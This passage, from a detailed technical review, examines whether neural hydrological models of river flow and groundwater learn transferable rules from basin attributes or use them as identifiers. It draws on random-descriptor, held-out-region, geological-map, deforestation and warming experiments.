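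The 2024 paper concluded that the model "does not show entity awareness" and uses static features "merely as unique identifiers". The corrigendum says the study's overall conclusions remain unchanged, because time-series features were not its main concern. That is reasonable for the environmental attributes, since the model still did slightly worse on unseen wells with them than with no attributes, but it is too strong for static inputs in general. However, the corrigendum also points out that time-series features are little use for predicting levels at an unmeasured location, because they require a record of past levels there.

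The evidence on environmental attributes is also less clear than the averages suggest, because the differences between models are small compared with the variation between runs. The corrected score was 0.711 with environmental attributes, 0.687 with 18 random digits and 0.732 with no attributes. The 10% to 90% range was 0.64 to 0.76 with environmental attributes and 0.61 to 0.74 with 18 random digits. The network may have learned a little from the environmental attributes, but not enough to offset the harm from using them to identify basins.

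### Why an unfamiliar code does harm

On a new well, a meaningless code pushes the network's prediction in a more or less arbitrary direction instead of leaving it at the average response. The network has no built-in way to treat a code as unknown, so it multiplies the new digits by the same weights as any others.

A simple calculation shows how much this could cost. Suppose that in a given week the wells differ from their average response by amounts with a variance of V. A model that always predicts the average response has a squared error of V from this source. Now suppose a model answers an unfamiliar code with the response of one arbitrary training well. It is wrong by the difference between two independent deviations, and the square of that difference averages 2V. If the model blends n training wells in equal parts, the error is

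V × (1 + 1/n)

An arbitrary guess is therefore always worse than the average, and at worst doubles this part of the error.

The groundwater scores roughly fit this picture. With 18 random digits, the NSE on seen wells is 0.822, which means an error of 0.178 as a share of each well's variance. The no-attribute model's error on unseen wells is 0.268, so not knowing the well adds about 0.09 to the error, which serves as an estimate of V. With unfamiliar 18-digit codes, the error is 0.313, about 0.135 above the seen-well error, or 1.5V. A blend of two training wells would give the same figure. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the smaller training set in the unseen-unit test, so the match may be partly luck.

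The variation between runs also suggests that the guesses are arbitrary. In the original 2024 results for environmental attributes and time-series features, the NSE of a typical unseen well varied by about 0.5 across the ten runs, compared with about 0.05 for seen wells. The faulty code was still attaching the wrong descriptions at that point, so these figures come from networks that had learned to rely on descriptions and were then given uninformative ones. A network's accuracy on a given well then depends heavily on its random starting weights.

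### Why some wells lose nothing

The averages hide large differences between wells. At one well, the versions with static inputs all scored above 0.8 when the well was in the training data, while the no-attribute model scored 0.169. This well responds unusually to weather, so the average response is a poor guess, and the network must identify the well to predict it accurately. In the unseen-unit test, the versions with static inputs could no longer identify it, and their predictions resembled those of the no-attribute model.

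At another well, every version scored above 0.8 on both tests. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda think that wells like this one respond in the average way, so the network predicts them almost as well when it can't identify them. An unfamiliar code could still push the prediction away from the average, but they saw no obvious drop in scores in such cases. All the wells behave more or less like one of these two examples, though there is no sharp boundary between the two groups.

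The corrigendum does not include corrected plots of individual wells, so the unseen-well results in these examples still come from the faulty code. The seen-well scores are unaffected, and they show how much wells differ in their dependence on a label. A study that happened to include mostly average wells would find that attributes hardly matter, regardless of how the network used them.

### Shuffling one input at a time

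Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda also measured how much the trained networks relied on each input. They used permutation importance, which involves randomly shuffling the values of one input at a time and recording how much the error grows. Shuffling any weather input increased the error by orders of magnitude more than shuffling any static input. The networks relied on each environmental attribute about as much as on a random number.

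They conclude that the model gets most of its information from the weather. That is probably right, since the no-attribute model reaches 0.735 without any static inputs. But shuffling one input at a time will underestimate the importance of a code. If one of the 18 digits changes, the other 17 still identify the well, and the prediction may hardly change. Removing all 18 lowers the score from 0.822 to 0.735. Real attributes also overlap with one another, so low importance for each one doesn't mean the whole set is unimportant.

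Two time-series features stood out: the strength of the yearly cycle and the average time a well's level stays high once it has risen above its 80th percentile. In 2024, Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda thought the second might be the only static input whose meaning carried over to other wells. The corrected scores support the suspicion that at least some of the time-series features had such meaning.

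### Would more wells help?

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda give several reasons why the environmental attributes may have done so poorly. A set of 108 wells may contain too few similar ones for a network to learn how aquifer type or soil affects groundwater. The wells also came from a collection in which climate largely controls the water level, so the ground has less influence on it. The attributes were also doubtful, since most were read off national maps at the well's location and groundwater can behave quite differently over short distances. Finally, hydrogeologists have no established list of attributes like the one in CAMELS-US.

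In the corrected results, the time-series features transferred well with the same 108 wells and the same two-branch network, so neither the sample size nor the architecture prevents a network from learning a general rule. The quality of the attributes looks like a larger part of the problem. More wells could still help, because a weak link between attributes and behaviour takes more examples to learn than a strong one.

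In 2024 they planned to repeat the work with a larger dataset. Kunz, Schulz and colleagues, a group that also includes Broda, have since trained models on data from 5,288 German wells in *Towards a global spatial machine learning model for seasonal groundwater level predictions* (2025). The models forecast groundwater levels up to 12 weeks ahead, and the better one had a median NSE of 0.5. Its NSE was above 0.68 at a quarter of the wells and below 0 at 15% of them. Forecasts tended to be better where wells were close together.

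These scores are not comparable with those for the 108 wells, because the task and the selection of wells differ. They also don't show how the models use attributes. The models received past groundwater levels as an input, and a well's recent levels can reveal a lot about how it behaves without any attributes. Better forecasts in areas with many wells could mean the models learn from similar neighbours, but those areas may also have more predictable groundwater. Finding out would require repeating the random-number and no-attribute comparisons at this scale.

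### Random descriptors for 3,044 basins

For rivers, a much larger random-number experiment now exists. Degenne, Bourgin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Temporal and Spatial Transferability of a Water Balance Model*, used 3,044 basins in eight countries. Their model predicts annual flow and combines a neural network with a simple equation:

Flow in year n = a × ΔP + b × ΔE + c × ΔS + d × M

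ΔP, ΔE and ΔS are the year's departures from the basin's average in precipitation, potential evaporation (the water that could evaporate if enough were available) and a measure of how much the two coincide during the year. M is the river's long-term mean flow, estimated with a standard climate formula. The network takes 26 descriptors of a basin and outputs the four coefficients a, b, c and d.

This makes it unusually easy to tell a rule from a lookup. The network never receives the yearly weather, so it only has to turn a description into four numbers. Memorising the entire dataset would require storing about 12,000 numbers, and the network has roughly 265,000 weights.

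Degenne and colleagues replaced the descriptors with random values drawn from a normal distribution. On new years for the same basins, the model's performance fell only slightly, and most of the loss was in basins that it already predicted poorly, with an NSE below about 0.46. On new basins, random descriptors did much worse than real ones. The coefficients also varied much less from basin to basin, so the network was predicting the same generic response for nearly every new basin.

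They conclude that the model uses descriptors mainly as identifiers on familiar basins and as physical information on new ones. The scores support this as a description of what each test requires, but it is less certain as a description of the network, which learns one function of the descriptors and applies it in both tests. A network trained on real descriptors may have learned a partly general rule that works on both, and the random-number experiment on familiar basins can't rule that out.

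Degenne and colleagues also contrast their model with the LSTM of Li and colleagues, and suggest that hybrid models may depend more on the meaning of descriptors. But the results aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 result from Li and colleagues covers only basins in the training set. Random vectors worked on training basins in both studies, and the difference appears only on new basins.

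With real descriptors, the equation predicted yearly departures from the mean almost as well on new basins as on familiar ones, but its errors in the long-term mean were much larger. The content of the descriptors also mattered most for predicting the mean. This may help explain why the groundwater model without attributes did so well on unseen wells. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda had rescaled each well's levels using its own record, so their network never had to predict the average level of a new well.

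## Do the attributes help on rivers the model has never seen?

On unseen rivers, a network with real attributes does better than one with only weather inputs, but the gain is about a third as large as on familiar rivers. In 2019, hydrologists took high scores on unseen rivers as a sign that networks learn transferable knowledge from attributes. In 2025, Heudorfer and colleagues obtained similar scores and suggested that attributes may serve mostly as identifiers. Both interpretations can be partly right, because a network can use attributes in both ways at once.

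### The case for transfer

In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on the 531 CAMELS-US basins, holding out one group of basins at a time. They tested each network on the basins held out from its training, and the median NSE was 0.69.

They compared this with two established models. SAC-SMA, a traditional model that treats a basin as a few connected stores of water, scored 0.64, even though its parameters had been tuned separately to each basin using 15 years of that basin's flow record. The US government's National Water Model scored 0.58. At the median, the network beat SAC-SMA without any flow data from the rivers it was predicting. Kratzert and colleagues concluded that attributes typically contain enough information about how basins differ to support accurate predictions on new ones.

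The comparison with SAC-SMA doesn't show how much the attributes contributed, because an LSTM also processes weather differently. It may do well on a new river simply because it has learned from hundreds of basins how rain and snow generally turn into flow. Measuring the attributes' contribution requires training the same network without them and testing it on the same unseen basins.

### Early checks for memorisation

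In their other 2019 paper, which introduced the modified "entity-aware" LSTM, Kratzert and colleagues looked for signs that the network was remembering individual basins. They rescaled the attributes to a standard deviation of 1 and, after training the networks, added random noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1. They drew 50 sets of noise for each basin at each noise level.

Noise of 0.1 or 0.2 made little difference. As the noise grew, the median NSE fell gradually, from 0.71 with no noise to 0.48 at the highest level. Kratzert and colleagues reasoned that a network that had memorised each exact set of attributes would fail abruptly, and took the gradual decline as a sign that it had learned a smooth relation between attributes and flow.

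But a lookup table could produce the same curve. Noise with a standard deviation of σ moves a basin by about σ × √27, or 5.2σ, in the space of 27 attributes. If the attributes were independent, two random basins would typically be √54, or 7.3, apart. Noise of 0.2 moves a basin by only about 1, so a lookup would still match most basins correctly. With more noise, mismatches would start earlier for some basins than for others. Each basin's prediction might change abruptly, but the median over 531 basins would still decline smoothly.

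The test does show that the network relied heavily on its attributes. At the highest noise level, its median NSE was 0.48, lower than the 0.59 a standard LSTM reached without attributes. The weakest basins suffered most, with the 5th-percentile NSE dropping from 0.34 to −0.94. But wrong attributes would hurt a network in this way whether it used them as evidence about how a basin behaves or as labels to identify it.

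Kratzert and colleagues also examined which basins the network treated as similar. In their modified LSTM, the attributes alone set the input gate, so each basin has a fixed list of 256 gate values. They sorted the basins into five or six groups by these values and checked how well the groups accounted for 13 features of the flow record, such as average flow and the share of flow that comes from slow sources. These groups did about as well as or better than groups based on the raw attributes for every feature except the date by which half the year's flow has passed.

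This is weak evidence of learning, because the raw attributes already put similar basins together. A gate that computes a smooth function of the attributes will tend to preserve those groups, even with random weights. Training had changed something, since the groups were more clearly separated when based on gate values than on raw attributes. But clearer separation could also help a network tell basins apart.

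The ranking of the attributes is more informative. Kratzert and colleagues measured how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each attribute. Mean precipitation and aridity came first, followed by basin area and elevation, while most soil attributes were near the bottom. Climate and terrain ranked highest in all eight training runs. A network that needed only a label could use any attributes that separate the basins, so the consistently high ranking of climate suggests that the content of the attributes mattered. However, the climate attributes are also numerous and overlap, which may make them easier for a network to use, whether as labels or for their content.

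All of these checks used basins from the training set. They can show what the network responds to, but not whether its response is right for a new river.

### Holding out whole regions

When researchers hold out basins at random, a held-out basin often has neighbours in the training set with similar climate and rock. In *Deciphering the Mechanism of Better Predictions of Regional LSTM Models*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made the test harder by dividing the contiguous United States into seven regions, training on six and predicting the seventh. They used 363 CAMELS-US basins, leaving out the snowiest ones and those that a traditional model predicted badly.

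They hypothesised that attributes help on new rivers because the network uses them to infer how a basin produces its flow, for example through surface runoff or slow seepage from groundwater, and then applies that mechanism to new basins. They couldn't see this directly inside the network, so they compared the network with others trained separately on each class of basin. One set of classes came from an earlier study that grouped basins by mechanism, and another came from clustering the attributes.

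| Training basins | Static inputs | Median NSE in unseen regions |
|---|---|---|
| All in the other six regions | None | 0.568 |
| All in the other six regions | 24 attributes | 0.599 |
| Only those with the same flow mechanism | None | 0.616 |
| Only those in the same attribute cluster | None | 0.570 |

Attributes improved the score in 192 of the 363 basins, and mechanism classes improved it in 216; 132 basins were in both groups. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.61 across all 363 basins. Yu and colleagues concluded that a network with attributes can infer the mechanisms and apply them to ungauged basins.

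The agreement is weaker than it looks. If the two kinds of improvement were unrelated, about 114 basins would still improve under both by chance. The correlation is also partly built in, because both gains are measured from the same no-attribute score. If that network happened to do badly on a basin, both alternatives would appear to help there. Call the no-attribute score N and the other two A and B. If the three varied independently and by the same amount, the correlation would be

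corr(A − N, B − N) = var(N) / (var(N) + var(A)) = 0.5

An observed correlation of 0.61 is therefore only modest evidence that attributes and mechanism classes do the same job.

The mechanism classes also depend on each basin's own flow record, as Yu and colleagues point out, so nobody could use them on a river that has never had a gauge. They are still useful for comparison. When the researchers chose training basins using knowledge of how the test river behaves, the median was only 0.017 higher than with ordinary attributes. That knowledge may be worth more than this, because splitting the basins into classes left each network with less training data, and one class had only ten basins. Smaller training sets may also explain why grouping basins by their attributes brought almost no gain.

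The benefit of attributes was uneven. The median score rose by 0.031, but the median change in an individual basin was only 0.009, and 171 basins did no better with attributes than without them. LSTMs outscored SAC-SMA in the 2019 test, but on these 363 basins the LSTM with attributes scored 0.599 and SAC-SMA tuned to each basin scored 0.606. The two studies used different sets of basins, so the harder test may not account for all of that change.

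### Three versions of the same network

The comparison by Heudorfer and colleagues in 2025 isolates the contribution of attributes more cleanly. They used all 531 basins and trained three versions of the same LSTM, five times each:

- one with the 27 CAMELS attributes
- one with 30 weather summaries, which are the mean and standard deviation of each of the 15 weather inputs
- one with weather inputs alone

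The 15 weather inputs are five variables, such as precipitation and solar radiation, each taken from three datasets. Heudorfer and colleagues chose weather summaries because they come from data the network already receives and need no maps of soil, rock or vegetation.

On familiar basins, the version with CAMELS attributes matched a leading benchmark, whose median NSE is 0.797 when scored the same way. The version with weather summaries scored slightly lower, and the version without static inputs was clearly worse. On unseen basins the order was the same, but the medians were much closer together, from 0.639 to 0.690. The version without static inputs scored about the same on both tests, so the attributes raised median NSE by roughly 0.16 on familiar basins and 0.05 on unseen ones.

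Heudorfer and colleagues infer that the network mostly relies on knowing each basin's exact combination of inputs, which works on basins it was trained on but fails when the combination is new. They also argue that most of the information in the CAMELS attributes is redundant, because simple weather summaries can nearly replace them. In support of this, a separate statistical comparison found considerable overlap between the weather summaries and the attributes for climate, terrain and vegetation.

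They think the network learns something general, and they see "at least some degree of entity awareness" in the small advantage on unseen basins and in the mixed results of a test in which they reduced forest cover by hand. But predictions for many basins were somewhat better without the CAMELS attributes, and those basins followed no clear regional pattern.

### Why a perfect learner would also score lower

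Heudorfer and colleagues judge the network by how close its score on unseen basins comes to its score on familiar ones. This standard is practical, but the network could fail to meet it even after learning everything there is to learn from the attributes.

In the earlier example, a basin's drainage time in days is 50 times its sand fraction. This version adds unmapped cracks in the rock, which make each basin drain 5 days slower or faster. Four training basins have sand fractions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and they drain in 15, 15, 35 and 35 days. Two new basins have sand fractions of 0.3 and 0.7, and their cracks are equally likely to add or subtract 5 days. The table gives the average error of four models.

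| Model | Error on training basins (days) | Average error on new basins (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 25 days everywhere | 10 | 10 |
| Knows the sand rule and remembers each training basin's 5-day correction | 0 | 5 |
| Looks up the training basin with the most similar sand fraction | 0 | 5 |
| Looks up an arbitrary training basin when the basin is new | 0 | 12.5 |

The second model has learned the sand rule perfectly, yet its error rises from 0 to 5 days on new basins. It uses the sand fraction as a label on the training basins because it has no other way to retrieve their corrections. So a large fall in score can show that a network uses attributes as identifiers on familiar basins, as Heudorfer and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has failed to use them as evidence.

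Results from two traditional models, mHM and VIC, suggest how large the effect of missing information could be. Kratzert and colleagues collected these results for 447 basins. Other researchers had tuned each model both separately for every basin and with one shared set of formulas that turn attributes into the model's parameters. The median NSE fell from 0.67 with separate tuning to 0.53 with shared formulas for mHM, and from 0.55 to 0.31 for VIC.

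A small set of shared formulas can memorise little about hundreds of basins, so these losses probably reflect what the attributes and formulas fail to capture. The losses are at least as large as the LSTM's drop of about 0.11 from familiar to unseen basins. The comparison is loose, because rigid formulas may fail to use information that a network could, but it shows that a gap of this size can arise without unusual memorisation.

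The unseen-basin test also reduces the training data, from 531 basins to about 425 for each network in the 2025 study. This seems to have hardly harmed what the networks learned about weather, because the version without static inputs kept its score. It may have harmed what they learned about attributes more, since each basin provides only one example of how attributes relate to behaviour. Scoring each network on its own 425 training basins in the test years would show how much of the fall in score comes from having fewer basins.

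### A general rule or a similar neighbour?

The size of the fall doesn't show which explanation is right, but the comparison with the no-attribute network rules out the possibility that the network treats new attributes only as an arbitrary code. If it did, it would do worse than the no-attribute network, as happened with random numbers in the groundwater study. The network with attributes scored about 0.05 higher, so at least some of what it learned from them must carry over to new rivers. The benefit from that part may be larger than 0.05, because any harm from misapplied labels would already have lowered the score.

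In the example, looking up the most similar training basin gives the same error on new basins as knowing the rule, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two. Heudorfer and colleagues allow for something like this lookup when they describe the attributes as identifiers of a basin "or catchment group".

In a 2026 follow-up study, Heudorfer and colleagues trained almost the same LSTM with different static inputs and tested each version on unseen basins from the same set of 531. The results suggest that similarity between neighbouring basins accounts for much of the attributes' benefit.

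| Static inputs | Median NSE on unseen basins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.634 |
| Coordinates | 0.664 |
| Weather summaries | 0.673 |
| Elevation and area | 0.678 |
| 27 CAMELS attributes | 0.696 |

The coordinates are four numbers that give the latitude and longitude of a basin's edges. They contain no direct information about slope, soil or rock, but they provide about half the gain that the CAMELS attributes do. They probably help because basins that are close together tend to have similar climates and landscapes. A network can then apply what it learned from nearby training basins, or learn broad regional patterns, but neither would help much on another continent.

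If the CAMELS attributes work partly in the same way, they should help less when no neighbouring basins are in the training set. This fits the results from Yu and colleagues, where the attributes added 0.031 with whole regions held out, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 in the studies that split the basins into five groups. But Yu and colleagues also left out very snowy basins, where attributes such as the snow fraction might have helped most. Running both tests on the same basins with the same network would show how much of the difference comes from neighbours.

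### Weather summaries can be evidence too

The near-tie between weather summaries and CAMELS attributes is ambiguous for a different reason. The 30 averages and standard deviations are enough to identify a familiar basin, so a tie there is unsurprising. They can help on unseen basins only if they carry information that transfers, and in 2026 they provided more than half as much gain as the full CAMELS set.

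Climate attributes add information even though they are calculated from the weather inputs. The LSTM receives one year of weather at a time, so without a long-term average it can't distinguish a basin that is normally dry from one having an exceptionally dry year. Climate also shapes vegetation and soil over centuries, so a basin's average rainfall and temperature give some indication of what grows there and how the ground holds water.

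The near-tie is therefore better evidence about which attributes are useful than about whether the network uses them as labels. Once the network is given a basin's long-term climate, the CAMELS figures for slope, soil and rock add fairly little. This may be because climate controls most of the differences between these rivers, because the network hasn't learned to use the other figures, or because those figures are poor.

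### Testing whether better maps help

do Nascimento, Rudlang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Geological Map Detail*, tested the last of these possibilities. They changed the quality of the geological attributes and kept everything else the same. Their 130 basins lie in two European river systems, the Moselle and the Garonne, where earlier work had found that rock strongly affects flow.

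Three numbers described each basin's geology: the shares of its area with low, medium and high permeability (how easily water passes through the rock). These numbers came from a global map, a more detailed European map, or a regional map with still more detail. The global map, which is also the source of the limestone attribute in CAMELS-US, can be badly wrong locally. It classes only 4% of the Moselle area as low-permeability, compared with 19% on the regional map, and it shows high permeability in a north-western area where the two better maps show low permeability.

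The LSTM also received 17 other attributes, such as elevation, aridity and soil texture. For comparison, do Nascimento and colleagues trained one version without geology and one with random geology. They trained on 60% of the basins, used another 20% to choose the best stage of training, and tested on the remaining 20%, rotating the groups until they had tested every basin.

On new basins and new years, the median NSE ranged only from 0.79 with random geology to 0.82 with the regional map. The researchers calculated these scores from the square root of flow, which gives floods less weight, so the scores are not comparable with those for CAMELS-US. The regional map's lead over every other version was statistically significant, and the differences were largest among the worst-predicted basins.

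Geology mattered more for particular features of the flow. The next table gives the correlation, across basins, between observed and predicted values of two such features. The baseflow index is the share of flow that comes from slow sources such as groundwater. The slope of the flow duration curve measures how much a river varies between high and low flow.

| Geological input | Baseflow index | Slope of flow duration curve |
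|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Global map | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| European map | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Regional map | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Predictions on new basins improved steadily from the global permeability map to the regional one. This suggests that the network learned something about permeability that applies to new basins, even with only about 78 basins to train on. If it had used the permeability figures only to tell basins apart, a more accurate map would not have helped on new ones. The improvement also suggests that poor attribute data account for part of the performance gap between familiar and unseen rivers in other studies.

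Some of these differences may be noise. Random geology raised the correlation for the flow duration curve from 0.33 to 0.44, although it contains no information about the basins. For the baseflow index, the regional map reduced errors significantly only when compared with random geology. The two river systems were also favourable cases, and many test basins had training basins nearby, so a network could have improved by finding a better-matched neighbour as well as by learning a general rule.

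### How much is a gain of 0.05?

Heudorfer and colleagues describe the advantage of attributes on unseen basins as marginal. Attributes raise NSE by about 0.05 on these basins, compared with about 0.16 on familiar ones. They reduce the error, measured as 1 − NSE, by only about 14%, from 0.361 to 0.310.

The gain of 0.05 is substantial by other standards. In the 2019 test, an LSTM with no local flow data beat a traditional model tuned to 15 years of local flow data by the same amount. It is also twice the further gain of 0.025 that Heudorfer and colleagues obtained in 2026 by combining newer attributes with a modified network.

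The median may also understate the benefit for unusual rivers. On familiar basins, Kratzert and colleagues found that attributes raised the mean NSE about twice as much as the median, because far fewer basins had very poor predictions. The same could be true on unseen basins, and the results for the Moselle and Garonne suggest it is. For a flood forecaster, avoiding very poor predictions on a few rivers may matter more than slightly improving them on a typical river.

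A gain of 0.05 is worth having for predictions on ungauged rivers, and Heudorfer and colleagues recommend using the full set of attributes. The gain is much less impressive as evidence that the network has learned how landscapes control rivers, because coordinates can reproduce half of it.

### Why rivers gave a better result than wells

In the groundwater study, predictions on unseen wells were slightly worse with environmental attributes than with none. Heudorfer and colleagues say the difference arose because that study used a two-branch network, less reliable attributes and fewer units.

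The corrected groundwater results already suggested that the quality of the attributes was the most likely of these causes, and the experiment with geological maps supports that. The map experiment also showed signs of transfer with even fewer training basins than the groundwater study had wells.

The prediction task also differed. The groundwater network worked with rescaled levels, whereas a river network has to predict the actual amount of flow, and climate attributes contain a good deal of information about that amount. Rescaling each river's flow in the same way and repeating the comparison with and without attributes would show how much of the attributes' benefit on new rivers comes from getting the overall amount right.

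## What happens when an attribute is changed by hand?

Planners often want to know how a river would respond to a change in its basin, such as forest loss or a warmer climate. *Assessing Streamflow Alteration from Land-Use and Land Cover Changes*, a 2024 preprint, notes that land management policies often overlook the effect on water users downstream, probably because there is no established way to estimate it. A trained network seems to make the estimate easy, since one can lower the basin's forest fraction, keep the weather the same and run the model again.

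Lowering a basin's forest fraction by hand gives a useful prediction only if the network uses forest fraction as evidence of how a basin behaves. If the network uses it only as part of a label, the changed label matches no basin, and the predicted flow could rise or fall. Heudorfer and colleagues rank predicting a changed basin as a harder kind of generalisation than predicting a new one.

If researchers remove a forest in the model's input while the real one is still standing, they can't calculate an NSE, because there is no flow record for the basin without its forest. They can instead use metamorphic testing, in which they change an input when they know at least the direction of its effect, and check whether the output moves that way. For example, more rain should produce more flow.

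An accurate model can still fail such a test. *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* (Yang and Chui, 2021) found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the consistency of its predictions.

### Removing half the forest

Trees return a lot of water to the air, so cutting them down usually leaves more for the river. In 2025, Heudorfer and colleagues tested whether their LSTM would predict this. They picked 63 CAMELS-US basins where deforestation was very likely to increase flow. For each basin, they lowered the forest fraction by 50% and the yearly maximums of leaf area and green cover by 18%, based on field studies. They did not retrain the network or change the weather inputs. Each prediction came from a network trained without that basin.

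Averaged over five training runs, predicted flow rose by a statistically significant 6.9%. But it fell in 43% of the basins, and only two of the five runs showed a significant rise on their own. Heudorfer and colleagues cite a large review of field studies, according to which nobody has ever observed a fall in flow after forest loss, though it is possible in theory. They also expected the loss of half the forest to change a river's flow much more than the model predicted.

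A network that had learned the effect of forest would predict a rise in flow in nearly every basin and run, while one that looked up an arbitrary training basin would predict rises and falls about equally often. The results are in between. If 43% means 27 of the 63 basins, predicted flow rose in the other 36. Tossing a coin for each basin would give at least that many rises about one time in six, so the number of rises is weak evidence that the network learned a rule. The average rise is better evidence because it also reflects the size of the changes.

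The five networks differed only in their random starting weights, so the disagreement between runs suggests that the training data don't determine how the network responds to forest loss. Like the rule and the lookup, the networks can fit the real basins equally well and still respond differently to an altered one.

### Why a general rule can give the wrong direction

If a network predicts less flow when forest cover is reduced, that doesn't prove it used forest cover to identify basins. Forests tend to grow where there is plenty of rain, so forested basins often have more flow than open ones, even though the trees themselves reduce it. A network could learn this association, which would help it predict flow in many new basins.

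Suppose that a basin's yearly flow is half its rainfall, minus 200 mm times its forest fraction. Three training basins have 600, 1,000 and 1,400 mm of rain and forest fractions of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so their flows are 300, 420 and 540 mm. All four models below fit these basins perfectly. The table shows what each predicts for a new basin with 1,200 mm of rain and a forest fraction of 0.6, and for the wettest training basin after its forest fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

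| What the model learned | New basin (mm) | Wettest basin with half its forest (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 480 | 620 |
| Flow = 120 + 0.3 × rain | 480 | 540 |
| Flow = 300 + 300 × forest fraction | 480 | 420 |
| A lookup of the most similar training basin | 420 or 540 | 420 or 540 |

The first three models are exactly right about the new basin, but only the first predicts the rise from 540 to 620 mm. The second predicts no change, and the third predicts a fall. The lookup predicts no change if it still matches the altered basin to the original, and a fall if it switches to the middle basin. So a model can score well on unseen basins without being able to predict the effect of cutting down a forest. A model that gets this effect wrong doesn't necessarily rely on labels.

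Real data are less extreme, because rainfall and forest cover aren't perfectly correlated. But because each basin's static attributes stay fixed during training, the network can learn the effect of forest only from differences between forested and open basins, not from changes in one basin after it loses its forest. Human activity has had little effect on the basins in CAMELS-US, so many of those with little forest are naturally open, and a recently cleared basin may behave differently.

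Land cover data that change over time could supply the missing examples. *Assessing Streamflow Alteration from Land-Use and Land Cover Changes* compares LSTMs that were trained on thousands of US gauges and given either no land cover data, fixed data or data updated every year. Only the LSTMs given yearly data can learn how a river's flow changes along with its land cover.

### Warming the attributes as well as the weather

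Climate scenarios raise a further problem, because several static attributes are long-term climate averages. If researchers warm the daily temperatures but leave the attributes unchanged, the network receives warm weather with attributes that describe a cold basin. If they update the attributes too, the new values may fall outside the range of the training data.

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, trained an LSTM and two modified versions of it on 141 basins around the Great Lakes, then raised temperatures by 4 °C while keeping rainfall the same. Warmer air should evaporate more water and reduce average flow. When they changed only the weather inputs, predicted flow fell in the typical basin. When they also updated the attributes that depend on temperature, such as aridity and snow fraction, the networks predicted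 more flow in 15% to 40% of basins, depending on the network and the method used to calculate evaporation, and the standard LSTM did worst.

This failure comes from the attributes, because the weather inputs and the networks were the same in both cases. The networks may have used the attributes as labels for basins they had trained on, so altering a few could have stopped them from recalling the right response. Wi and Steinschneider point instead to the narrow range of climates in the training data, which would make this a problem of extrapolation.

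Their results from a second LSTM support that explanation. It was trained on 531 basins across the United States, including much warmer ones, and its predictions for the Great Lakes region stayed stable whether or not the attributes were updated. If using attributes as labels were enough to cause the failure, this network should have been vulnerable too, since attributes can also serve as labels in a set of 531 basins. However, the two networks also used different weather data, so the difference in training basins may not fully explain the result.

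*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physics tests for river models, gives another example of attributes affecting the response to warming. Its case study ran a flood-forecasting LSTM on artificial weather and roughly average basin attributes. With warming, flow fell by 0.088 units for each unit of added evaporative demand, short of the 0.10 that the test required. Updating the climate attributes to match the warmer weather made the response stronger. If the network used these attributes only as an arbitrary label, there would be no reason to expect a change in that direction, so it seems to have learned something general from them. But the case study used only one artificial basin, and an arbitrary shift could also have strengthened the response by chance.

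### Failures that come from the weather inputs

Many failures under changed conditions have little to do with static attributes. For example, the national LSTM in the Great Lakes study gave stable predictions when the attributes changed, but it still predicted that 4 °C of warming would reduce flow by about 25%. Traditional models predicted a loss of only 6% to 9% when Wi and Steinschneider gave them the more realistic of two evaporation estimates.

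They found the likely cause by comparing pairs of US basins with almost the same average rainfall. A basin 4 °C warmer than its pair had about 20% less flow, but it also received about 9% more sunlight, which evaporates water too. The network had apparently learned the combined effect and applied all of it to a scenario where only temperature rose. This is the same kind of mistake as treating forest as a sign of a wet climate, but it comes from the daily weather.

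In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a test that helps separate the two sources of failure. They trained an LSTM on all 671 CAMELS-US basins and examined 12 basins that the LSTM and two traditional models all predicted very well. They then increased rainfall by 10% or temperature by 1 °C, leaving the attributes unchanged.

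All the models responded to extra rain as expected. In the four warm, low-lying basins, however, the LSTM often predicted more flow after warming, especially during floods, while the traditional models predicted less. Reichert and colleagues first suspected the attributes. They retrained the LSTM without several of them, including average rainfall and elevation, but the problem remained.

An LSTM trained only on the 211 basins below 300 metres did mostly predict a fall in flow, as it should, but versions trained on the 361 basins below 500 metres or the 515 below 1,000 metres still failed. These versions may have learned from snowy mountain basins that warmth brings meltwater, and then applied this where there was no snow. Attributes such as snow fraction should help a network tell snowy basins from snow-free ones, so poor use of attributes may have contributed to the failure even though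 nobody had changed them.

The same error is widespread. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* describes a method for measuring how an LSTM's predicted flow responds to a brief change in one weather input. The LSTM predicted flow well on ordinary tests in all 672 of the North American basins studied, but in more than 70% of the rain-dominated ones, a brief rise in temperature increased predicted flow even without rain.

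*Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026), a conference abstract on this work, lists shortcut learning among the possible causes, along with seasonal patterns and the mixing of different kinds of basin in training. If the cause is a shortcut, it involves a misleading pattern in the weather and doesn't require the network to identify the basin.

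Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) found a different limit when they tested LSTMs on extreme rain. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, they trained the models on Swiss basins and gave them storms of a size expected once in 50 to 300 years. Predicted flow never exceeded 60 mm a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not raise predicted flow further.

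Part of the reason is that the final layer limits how much flow each network can predict. The limit averaged 73 mm a day for these networks. The gates also kept much of the extra rain from entering the network's memory. For three of the largest floods, the rain increased by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, but the LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by only 6%. A hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a traditional model, predicted a rise of 51%.

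Baste and colleagues did not alter any attributes, and the ceiling on an LSTM's predictions would apply even if the network used attributes perfectly. An LSTM used to predict how deforestation would affect a 300-year flood could show almost no change only because its prediction was already near the maximum. The forest-removal test avoids this problem because it uses ordinary weather and measures average flow.

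### Basins unlike any in training

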